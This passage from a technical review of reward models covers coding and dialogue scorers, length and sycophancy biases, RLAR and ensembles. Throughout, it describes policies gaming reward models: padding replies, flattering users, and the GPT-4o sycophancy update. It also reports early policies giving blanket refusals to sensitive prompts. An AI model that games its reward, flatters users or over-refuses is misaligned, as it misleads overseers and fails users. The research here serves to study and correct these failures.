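How well a scorer selected the best attempt again did not predict how well it worked for training. Two early scorers improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but the first supported steady reinforcement learning and the second made it collapse. The second was worse at separating successes from failures across all trajectories. Its AUC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, was 0.095 lower, and its calibration error was three times as large. These differences matter more in reinforcement learning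 because it uses every score, while selection only needs the top-scoring attempt to be good.

Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUC and calibration matter, but their comparison can't separate the two because the second scorer was worse at both. Wen and colleagues found calibration a very weak predictor. The scorers' training data also differed in several ways. The first scorer learned from several models' trajectories, two thirds of them successful, while the second learned only from Claude's, one fifth of them successful. In separate tests, each of these differences roughly doubled or tripled the calibration error, so either could have contributed to the second scorer's failure.

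For the main reinforcement learning run, the team combined SWE-RM with tests:

reward = 1 + s if the tests pass, −0.5 + s if the agent doesn't finish, and s otherwise

Since s lies between 0 and 1, a patch that fails the tests can never receive a higher reward than one that passes. The reward model mostly ranks attempts with the same test result, which limits how much the policy can exploit it. The policy trained with both tests and the reward model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% using tests alone. The difference is only 15 problems, but using both also scored 1.5 to 2.5 points higher on four other benchmarks.

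The policy trained with SWE-RM alone improved faster at first than the one trained using test results as the reward, but it ended up weaker on SWE-bench Verified, probably because of errors in the scores. The two policies performed about equally on the other four benchmarks. When the scorer was poorly calibrated, having been trained on 5,000 trajectories, the policy finished 8 to 15 points behind the one trained with tests on those benchmarks.

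Agents' trajectories can also be too long for a fixed scorer. Most earlier models of this kind had a limit of 32,000 tokens, which was enough for only 12.5% of the trajectories in one of Shum and colleagues' tests. A limit of 128,000 tokens was enough for 99.5%.

Scorers that do well on benchmarks may not do well on ordinary work either. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) tested scorers on outcomes such as whether a project accepted the agent's code. Scorers trained only on benchmark trajectories had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48, no better than guessing.

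### Scoring tool calls

A tool call, such as a request to a booking system, is short structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) trained outcome reward models on 180,000 examples. Eleven open models attempted tasks with known answers, and each attempt that differed from the reference call became the rejected half of a pair. The team replaced function names with random strings so that the models could not recite memorised calls.

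In every pair, the good call came from a dataset and the bad one from a language model, so a scorer could partly learn to recognise machine-written calls. It must have learned more than that, because it also improved results when all the candidates came from one model. Using the largest ToolRM to choose among 32 calls from Qwen3-0.6B raised that model's average on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 64.4%.

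Stronger models gained much less, and some got worse. In multi-turn conversations, the same scorer lowered the score of xLAM-2, a model specialized for tool calls, from 67.0% to 61.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 65.3% to 63.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

Agarwal and colleagues report no reinforcement learning against ToolRM, but they used it to pick the better half of 16,000 examples for fine-tuning. The model trained on that half averaged 62.5%, compared with 61.0% for one trained on all the examples and 58.4% for one trained on a random half. This is encouraging, but the examples were fixed in advance, so no policy could adapt to ToolRM's mistakes.

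### Other languages, other criteria and stronger policies

Paul and colleagues tested about 50 reward models on some 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. Most were poor at judging correctness when the code came from real projects instead of programming contests, and many did little better than guessing on other qualities. The table compares AceCodeRM with two versions of Paul and colleagues' own model.

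| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| Themis, 8B, trained on correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Themis, 8B, trained on all five | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

Training on all five criteria did not reduce accuracy on correctness. The Themis scores are somewhat inflated because much of the training and test data, though from different projects, came from the same collection process.

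Training on more languages also barely lowered the score on Python. A Themis model trained on 50,000 pairs in Python alone scored 86.0% on Python but only 70% to 74% on C, C#, C++, Go and Java. Spreading the same number of pairs over all eight languages lowered the Python score to 85.2% and raised the score on each of those five by 12 to 15 points.

A reward model can be accurate on pairs of programs and still rank a larger set poorly. When Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 programs per contest problem, AceCodeRM-7B's ranking had almost no correlation with the test results in C++, Java or Python, while CodeScaler's correlation was about 0.44. This may help explain why AceCodeRM worked poorly as a reward model in reinforcement learning.

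In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained generative scorers to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. The training programs came from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the wrong ones passed at most half of their tests. On new problems of this kind, the best scorer was right 88.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% when models with 27 to 70 billion parameters wrote the programs, and to 66.8% when the small models wrote them but the wrong ones passed 70% to 90% of their tests. A policy that improves during training is likely to write more of these nearly correct programs, so a fixed scorer may face harder comparisons even if the policy never learns to exploit it.

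## Dialogue: preferences, length and repeated labelling

In mathematics and code, a developer can catch a faulty reward model by comparing its scores with an answer key or test results. In conversation, there is no answer key or test to show, for example, which of two replies about dealing with a difficult landlord is better. The reward model is therefore the only measure of quality during training, and to check it, developers must collect more judgements from people or from a model used in their place.

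### New people, familiar responses

A reward model may learn the particular tastes of the few people who labelled its data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this in 2022, in the InstructGPT experiment described earlier. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models with each group left out in turn. The models correctly predicted the left-out labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, almost as often as the training labellers agreed with each other (72.6%).

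This experiment varied only the people, and not by much, since all of the roughly 40 contractors had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions. The prompts were of the same kind, and most of the responses came from the same supervised policies, so the result doesn't measure accuracy on what a policy writes after reinforcement learning.

In a second test, labellers who had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. This test did use responses written after reinforcement learning, but GPT-3 was a weak baseline, and labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it in 85% of comparisons.

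### Anthropic's split-data experiment

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that Lambert describes, with one reward model for training and another for testing, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers chatted with a language model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers split about 140,000 comparisons from the two tasks between the two reward models.

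The two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples, and larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

The figure of 150,000 depends on the setup. Replies in these runs were limited to 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, and the KL penalty was very small (β = 0.001). Replies of ordinary length leave more room for padding and flattery, so the separation could easily come at a different point.

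In the same runs, reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training, and Bai and colleagues suggest why. When training has moved the policy a small distance ε from its start, KL divergence grows with ε², because it is zero at the start and can't be negative. The gain in reward grows with ε, because nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so the reward's gradient there isn't zero. The gain is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling it takes four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues' formulas also use √KL to measure distance.

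### A new reward model every week

Bai and colleagues blamed the separation on a lack of data about high-scoring replies. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added those comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy from scratch. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies more alike, so they gave the workers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

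The final reward model, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on comparisons of the earliest models' replies, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had selected (usually as the best of 16), and 67% on replies from the weekly policies. The training data included all three kinds of reply, so the decline can't be the result of the reward model going out of date. Bai and colleagues explain that good replies are harder to tell apart. A developer who sees accuracy fall on a new policy's replies therefore can't attribute the whole drop to unfamiliarity.

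To find out whether the fresh data helped, the team trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest models' replies and another with the same number split equally among the three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that newer data helps, with two reservations. A third of the mixture came from selecting replies with a reward model, which doesn't require retraining the policy every week. The crowdworkers had also probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better as well as newer.

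Even after retraining, the reward model predicted larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. Much of the gap came from a difference between training and testing that is specific to conversation. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a dialogue that other models had produced, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had written the earlier turns too. Changing a policy's replies also changes the prompts it receives later in the same conversation, and a prompt set collected in advance can't include those new prompts.

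The way the team collected its data caused another failure. Early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies scored at the top of the training data's range for harmlessness but still well inside it for helpfulness. Workers had steered the harmlessness conversations towards the more harmful reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The reward model had learned to penalise harmful replies, which a policy could avoid with a blanket refusal. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training.

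### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta followed a similar routine on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, for which annotators wrote prompts and chose between replies from two versions of the model. They worked in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, and the last four hold 55% of the total. Meta trained successively better reward models on this data and used them to train five generations of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

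Before each new generation, Meta collected comparisons of the latest model's replies because, it says, a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without exposure to the new kind of reply. *Llama 2* cites earlier work for this claim but does not test it by training a policy against an old reward model.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The paper breaks down their final accuracy by how strongly annotators preferred one reply:

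| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Safety model, safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

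The safety model's accuracy on helpfulness was not much better than chance, although both models were trained on conversations with the same assistant. The helpfulness model's accuracy fell much less when it was tested on safety.

The table also helps explain Anthropic's falling accuracies. As Llama 2 improved, the share of near-ties in each batch rose sharply. Suppose an early batch has equal numbers of all four kinds of pair, and a later one has 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in order from the clearest preferences to near-ties. The helpfulness model's overall accuracy would fall from 66.0% to 61.7%, even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged. Near-ties can also leave a policy with little to learn from, as happens when scores saturate in writing and roleplay (discussed in a later section).

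Meta checked for overoptimisation by also scoring the policies with a second reward model, trained on varied public data. The two models' scores hadn't diverged, which Meta suggests may be because of the repeated updates. But Meta's own reward models favoured its policies somewhat, giving the final version a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did as judge. The final version's win rate was still above 60% when GPT-4 was the judge.

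Anthropic and Meta both kept each dialogue reward model fixed while a policy trained against it, then replaced it with a new one. The runs were also short. When Meta used PPO, it trained for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 replies, or about 100,000 to 205,000 replies, which is close to the point where the scores of Anthropic's two reward models diverged. Meta collected 14 batches of labels at an estimated cost of $8 million, which is strong evidence that its developers expected old reward models to fail. Neither laboratory measured how quickly they would fail. Doing so would require testing an old reward model on each later policy's replies and allowing for the growing share of near-ties.

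### How a mild preference becomes a habit

New comparisons correct only the mistakes that labellers notice. If labellers favour long, tidy or agreeable replies, every new reward model will learn the same bias.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such leanings in 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular Skywork reward models. When only one of two replies used a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. Lists often do make an answer clearer, so this may be a sensible preference. But suppose a reward model learns exactly this rate and applies it to every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the list then adds

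log(0.655 / 0.345) ≈ 0.64

to the score. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the usual objective multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.64/0.1), or about 600. A policy that started out using lists half the time would end up using them 99.8% of the time, even for questions that a single sentence would answer. Labellers who chose lists two times out of three never asked for that.

To test whether reward models rely too heavily on such features, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choices were compared with those of four reward models. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time overall, compared with about 50% for random choices.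 They differed more than half the time for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time for lists, so people judging a single pair mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists.

Jargon is a clearer case of a reward model exaggerating its data. When only one reply in a training pair contained jargon, labellers chose it just 54.4% of the time. The rewritten pairs were artificial and full of jargon. They are better evidence of how the reward models handle extreme text than of how often such text would occur, although reinforcement learning readily produces it.

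### When longer answers account for the reward

Length is the best-measured feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions from StackExchange) and RLCD (synthetic conversations). They sorted replies into length bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each band before and after training. The average would rise if PPO had improved replies in ways other than length, but stay the same if PPO had only made replies longer and so moved them into higher-scoring bands.

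| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks, because replies grew so much during training that few length bands contained many replies from both before and after. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

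The last two columns show how often a panel of simulated annotators preferred the trained policy to the starting one. For the final column, Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and used

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With L at 156 tokens, the value for WebGPT, a 100-token reply earns 0.64, a 156-token reply earns 1 and a 230-token reply earns 0.53. This formula knows nothing about content, yet policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on human or synthetic preferences.

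Any preference the simulated annotators have for long replies can't be the whole explanation. The length-only WebGPT policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight replies from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers.

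Balancing the training data by length did not reliably help. On WebGPT, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Without length, the reward model had learned very little about which answers people preferred. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

### Newer reward models, reversed biases

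Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing wrong answers with correct ones that were either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An older model from OpenAssistant favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, including models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, preferred a wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded than when it was concise.

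All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and when both answers were wrong, they scored the confident one higher. Anthropic's reward models had the same weakness in 2022. In their worst error on one test, they scored a detailed but inaccurate account of American presidential elections far above an admission of not knowing. Crowdworkers' choices may have caused this, since the workers rarely checked facts and often chose replies with links that didn't work.

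Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The strongest penalty took 8 points off the reward for every 100 tokens.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
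|---|---|---|
| Average reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the reward model alone did not cause the damage. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the policy kept its knowledge but became worse at answering in its own words. A likely reason is that hedges and qualifications take up tokens and added little to the reward model's score.

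Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply. The same corrected reward model can improve one starting policy and harm another. To check a correction, a developer has to train a policy, or at least select replies, with the corrected model and then measure several traits besides the one it targeted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had worked without moving the problem elsewhere.

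### Agreeing with the user

Flattery and unwarranted agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, are harder to remove than length. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) selected replies with the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant. As selection became stronger, the chosen replies increasingly matched their feedback to the user's stated opinion and repeated the user's mistakes. Human judges also sometimes preferred a well-written reply that endorsed a false belief to one that corrected it, so the labels were partly responsible.

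Fein and colleagues measured how much of this remains. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added a suggestion from the user:

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
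| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The best of these is much better than the older model, but it still abandons a correct answer about a quarter of the time because a user suggested another. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and doubt by finding the direction in the network's internal activity that tracked each one and subtracting it. The same method failed for the bias towards agreeing with users, because it also made the reward models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

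Preference data may contain less flattery than these results imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets and found that preferred replies were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. But training can amplify a small preference for agreement. If labellers choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 52.5% of the time, the score gap is 0.1, and with β at 0.1 the best policy gives the more agreeable reply 73% of the time.

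Replacing human judges with a model and written principles doesn't necessarily remove the bias towards sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google language model, which had judged replies according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. Because the reward model was a weighted sum of readable criteria, the researchers could see the problem and increase the penalty for sycophancy. This made policies' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

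Training on newer feedback can even make a policy more sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that conspicuously flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings came from real conversations, so they reflected current use as closely as feedback can, but users can approve of a reply because it flatters them.

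## One reward model across several domains, and attempts to build sturdier ones

Developers often train one policy on mathematics, code, translation and conversation in the same run. They need either one reward model for all four or a way to pick a scorer for each prompt. Feng and colleagues compared the two options in their RLAR study of March 2026. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on about 11,000 prompts: 3,000 mathematics problems, 2,585 programming exercises, 3,000 translations and 2,500 conversations. Each run lasted 80 steps of GRPO, and only the source of the reward differed.

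### How RLAR finds a scorer

RLAR keeps a library of scoring functions, which at first contains only the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model. For each prompt, GPT-5 checks whether any function in the library suits the task. If none does, GPT-5 can search Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for a reward model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, then download it and write the code to run it. It can also write a checker in Python after sketching up to five designs. Typical checkers compare final numbers, run code against tests, or compute BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

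A downloaded model goes into the library if its new description matches its documentation, and a script goes in if its code looks sound and runs. Neither check compares the model's or script's scores with labelled examples. In one count, 112 of the agent's 118 scripts ran, and the agent managed to deploy 10 of the 21 reward models it had found.

RLAR's functions can also use a reference answer, which GPT-5 wrote where the dataset had none. Ordinary reward models score responses without one, so the comparison favours RLAR, especially in mathematics.

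### Seven sources of reward

Feng and colleagues tested four fixed reward models: two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, the translation scorer Seed-X, and the generative Skywork-Critic. They also tried GPT-5 as a judge and a set of hand-chosen rules. The rules were answer matching for mathematics, unit tests for code, a mix of BLEU and Seed-X for translation, and the Llama-based Skywork model for conversation. The averages cover nine tests.

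| Source of reward | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Llama, average | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.5 | 49.8 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 29.1 |
| Skywork, Llama-based | 11.3 | 47.6 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen-based | 16.2 | 46.6 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.5 |
| Seed-X | 1.2 | 42.2 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 35.1 |
| Skywork-Critic | 44.6 | 48.0 | 34.1 | 51.7 | 58.0 | 39.1 |
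| GPT-5 judge | 72.0 | 43.2 | 39.9 | 92.0 | 56.2 | 45.9 |
| Hand-chosen rules | 42.4 | 40.0 | 33.6 | 95.3 | 53.8 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 73.6 | 54.6 | 41.7 | 93.7 | 59.8 | 47.2 |

RLAR gives both policies their best average score, 10.4% above the starting score for Llama and 61.9% above it for Qwen. Training with the Llama-based Skywork reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to 11.3% for Llama and from 32.0% to zero for Qwen. Feng and colleagues call such results catastrophic failures and present them as evidence against relying on a single reward model.

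### Wrong mathematics or wrong format?

Qwen's zeros came from answer formatting rather than bad mathematics. The prompts called for "####" before a GSM8K answer and a LaTeX box around a MATH answer. Feng and colleagues read the responses and found that the three policies had adopted the MATH format for everything, so their GSM8K answers failed the test whether or not the number was right.

The same three policies improved by 16 to 53 points on MATH, where the box was correct. The highest MATH score in the experiment, 72.6%, came from training with Seed-X, which was built to judge translations. Qwen is very unlikely to have learned algebra from a translation scorer, so much of that rise probably also came from changes in how it presented its answers. Qwen's GSM8K score rose from 32% to over 90% in 80 steps under RLAR and the hand-chosen rules, which also suggests that it could already solve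 the problems and mainly learned how to present the answers.

The Qwen runs are good evidence that the reward model gives full marks to right answers in the wrong format, but not that it misjudges mathematics by preferring wrong solutions to right ones. The failure to check the format matters because a program that reads the policy's output will break if the format is wrong. It is also consistent with the Llama-based Skywork model's results on RewardBench 2, where precise instructions were its weakest area. But a developer could probably prevent it with a few lines of code that check the format, without replacing the reward model.

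The format error also greatly affects the headline result. Without GSM8K, Qwen averages 41.3 on the other eight tests under RLAR and 39.5 under Seed-X, so RLAR's lead shrinks from 12.0 points to 1.8.

The Llama runs are harder to interpret because Feng and colleagues don't report checking those responses for format errors. Under the Llama-based Skywork model, the score on GSM8K fell by 49 points and the score on the harder MATH by only 2, which again looks like a format problem. Other losses had nothing to do with "####". The score on MBPP, the set of simple Python exercises, fell from 41.2% to 7.8%, and GPT-5's rating of translations on one test fell from 77.3 to 45.3.

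Those losses support the complaint about single reward models. But the Qwen-based Skywork model, which Liu and colleagues trained with the same recipe, left the translation rating at 77.5 and lowered the MBPP score only to 36.0%, so narrow training data can't be the whole explanation.

Even the hand-chosen rules lowered Llama's scores, from 60.5% to 42.4% on GSM8K and from 49.8% to 40.0% on MATH. Answer matching has no training data, so unfamiliar responses can't have made it inaccurate. Llama's average response became half as long, which may explain the lower scores. BLEU penalises surplus words in translations, so the policy may have carried the terse style over to mathematics and written out less of its reasoning, but nobody has tested this explanation. Feng and colleagues give only one result per setting, so the variation between runs with the same scorer is unknown.

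Another experiment suggests that such collapses are not typical. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO against two older Skywork reward models. In both runs, its mathematics average fell from 67.6 to about 66.2, but its average over 20 benchmarks rose by about two points. Training against a different fixed reward model, InternLM2-Reward-20B, lowered the coding average from 70.7 to 58.6. A single reward model can harm one domain while improving the overall average, but a fall to near zero probably has another cause, such as a format error.

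### What RLAR costs and how well it selects

An 80-step run with GPT-5 as judge used about 120 million API tokens and more than 288 GPU-hours. RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours. At the earlier rate of $5 per GPU-hour, the GPU cost falls from more than $1,440 to $360. RLAR needs fewer tokens because GPT-5 mostly chooses or writes scorers instead of doing the scoring itself. Feng and colleagues show that RLAR is cheaper than a GPT-5 judge. They don't show that it is cheaper than the fixed reward models it is meant to replace, because they give no figures for the runs with one downloaded reward model, which needs no API tokens.

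RLAR also relies heavily on fixed reward models. In a count over more than 8,000 training samples, 96.4% of its scoring calls went to learned reward models, and 52.5% went to the same Llama-based Skywork model that did so badly alone. The count may cover a different mix of tasks from the main runs, since the appendix includes summaries and essays in the tasks counted. In the main experiment, removing the agent's ability to write checkers sharply lowered scores in mathematics and code, and choosing scorers at random lowered almost every score.

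Feng and colleagues tested the selection step separately, using 400 items from RewardBench 2 and the recorded scores of 50 leading reward models. For each item, an agent chose the model most likely to favour the right response clearly, meaning that a softmax over its scores for the four responses would give the right one a probability above one half.

| Way of scoring | Items passed |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 78.4% |
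| Best single model | 87.2% |
| Average of the top two | 87.4% |
| Choice by GPT-4o | 88.2% |
| Choice by GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| Perfect choice for every item | 93.5% |

GPT-5.1's lead over the best single model is about 13 items. Nearly all of it came from factual questions, mathematics and precise instructions, where single models are weakest. The agent chooses partly by reading the models' descriptions, which Feng and colleagues warn can be out of date or deliberately misleading.

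### Ensembles and what their members share

Averaging more of those models made the results worse. The top ten together passed 77.9% of the items, while all fifty passed 51.5%. Adding weaker models must have contributed to the drop. Reward models from different developers also use different scales, so one model with widely spread scores can affect the average more than several with narrowly spread scores.

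An *ensemble* usually avoids the problem of scale because a developer trains its members the same way, with different random seeds. The combined score can be the average or the minimum of the members' scores. The minimum is more cautious, because a response scores well only if every member scores it highly. Coste and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty that grows with the members' disagreement.

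Suppose each member's error has variance s², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The average of k members then has an error variance of

s² · ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/k )

Averaging removes only the independent part of the errors, so with ρ at 0.5, three members cut the variance by a third, and no number of members can cut it by more than half. In the earlier example of the winner's curse, a single model overrated the best-scoring of eight responses by about 0.7. Three members reduce that to 0.58, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5.

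Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested ensembles of three reward models and a method of their own. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on general preference data and tested them on HHH-Alignment, a separate set of response pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | 8,000 training pairs | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
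|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen, new scoring layers only | 68.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary | 65.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Average of three ordinary models | not reported | 72.2% | 76.8% |
| Ordinary, plus a text-generation loss | 71.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

With 400,000 pairs, the ensemble gained 3.4 points on this unfamiliar test and 0.7 on held-out pairs from the training source. Training and scoring both took three times as much compute. In reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues found that using the minimum of the ensemble's scores sometimes worked better than using the average, although the minimum was less accurate at picking the preferred response.

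Eisenstein and colleagues had already found the limit of this approach with their 25 reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. Ensembles led to better policies than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But reward hacking continued with both kinds of ensemble because the members made similar mistakes, which is to be expected when they learn from the same labels. If labellers favour lists, as they did in the Skywork data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, every member learns to favour lists, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal the problem. Few developers can also afford to pretrain several language models just to make the ensemble more varied.

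### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble's scoring cost comes from running every member on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the members' weights into a single network:

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k

This works if the members start from the same pretrained weights and fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly. When the changes are small, a network's output changes almost in proportion to them, so the averaged network gives roughly the average of the members' scores. Weights from separate pretraining runs don't correspond to one another, and averaging them would normally produce a useless network. WARM therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, although that kind of variety helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

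In summarisation, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The judge was a language model, so the figure may be different with human judges. The developer still has to train every reward model that WARM averages, but scoring takes no more compute than with one reward model.

### Keeping the language model's knowledge

Yang and colleagues' own method needs only one reward model. Normally, a scoring layer that starts out random replaces the language model's text-producing layer. Early in training, the corrections passed back from this layer can damage the internal features the network learned from text far more varied than any preference dataset. The table shows signs of such damage. With 8,000 pairs, training the whole network gave a less accurate scorer on the unfamiliar test than freezing the language model did, though with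 400,000 pairs it was clearly better.

Their remedy is to keep the text-producing layer beside the scoring layer and train both at once:

loss = (1 − α) · (preference loss) + α · (text-generation loss)

The text-generation loss falls as the network becomes more likely to write the preferred response, and α is only 0.01. To do well on both parts, the network has to keep internal features useful for both writing and scoring.

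The method has a theoretical motivation. Suppose a reward model should fit the labels and also give little away to the policy that exploits it best. For the usual objective with a KL penalty, that policy π* has a known formula, and for every response y,

highest achievable objective = r(y) − β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) )

If the scale is fixed so that the preferred responses' scores average zero, averaging both sides over those responses shows that the highest achievable objective is −β times the average of log(π*/π_ref). Lowering this value means making π* more likely to generate the preferred responses, which is what the text-generation loss does. In practice, Yang and colleagues replace π* with the separate text-producing layer, so the derivation suggests the loss but doesn't guarantee that it works.

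With 40,000 training pairs, the extra loss raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 78.7%, or about 18 more correct judgments on a test of only about 220 pairs. It raised accuracy on MT-Bench, another unfamiliar set, by 3.9 points. With 400,000 training pairs, the three-member ensemble scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than the model trained with the extra loss, 73.7% to 73.4%. The extra loss seems to help most when preference data is scarce.

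Yang and colleagues also trained policies using PPO with no KL penalty. With the other reward models, the gold score began to fall early in training, but with theirs it rose along with the proxy score. In a separate check on 100 prompts, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with their 7-billion-parameter reward model 73 times and the one trained with an ordinary reward model 21 times. The gold model was trained on the same dataset that supplied the prompts, and the PPO runs covered only 20,000 samples, so a longer run on other tasks might still fail.

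The extra loss requires no new data and adds only a little computation to training, and the text-producing layer isn't needed for scoring. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model took about 94 GPU-hours to train in this setup, so a three-member ensemble would take about 280 GPU-hours.

### Votes from a public forum

Developers can also train a reward model on a much larger and cheaper set of preferences before using any paid labels. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better. This gave them 15 million pairs, and they trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them.

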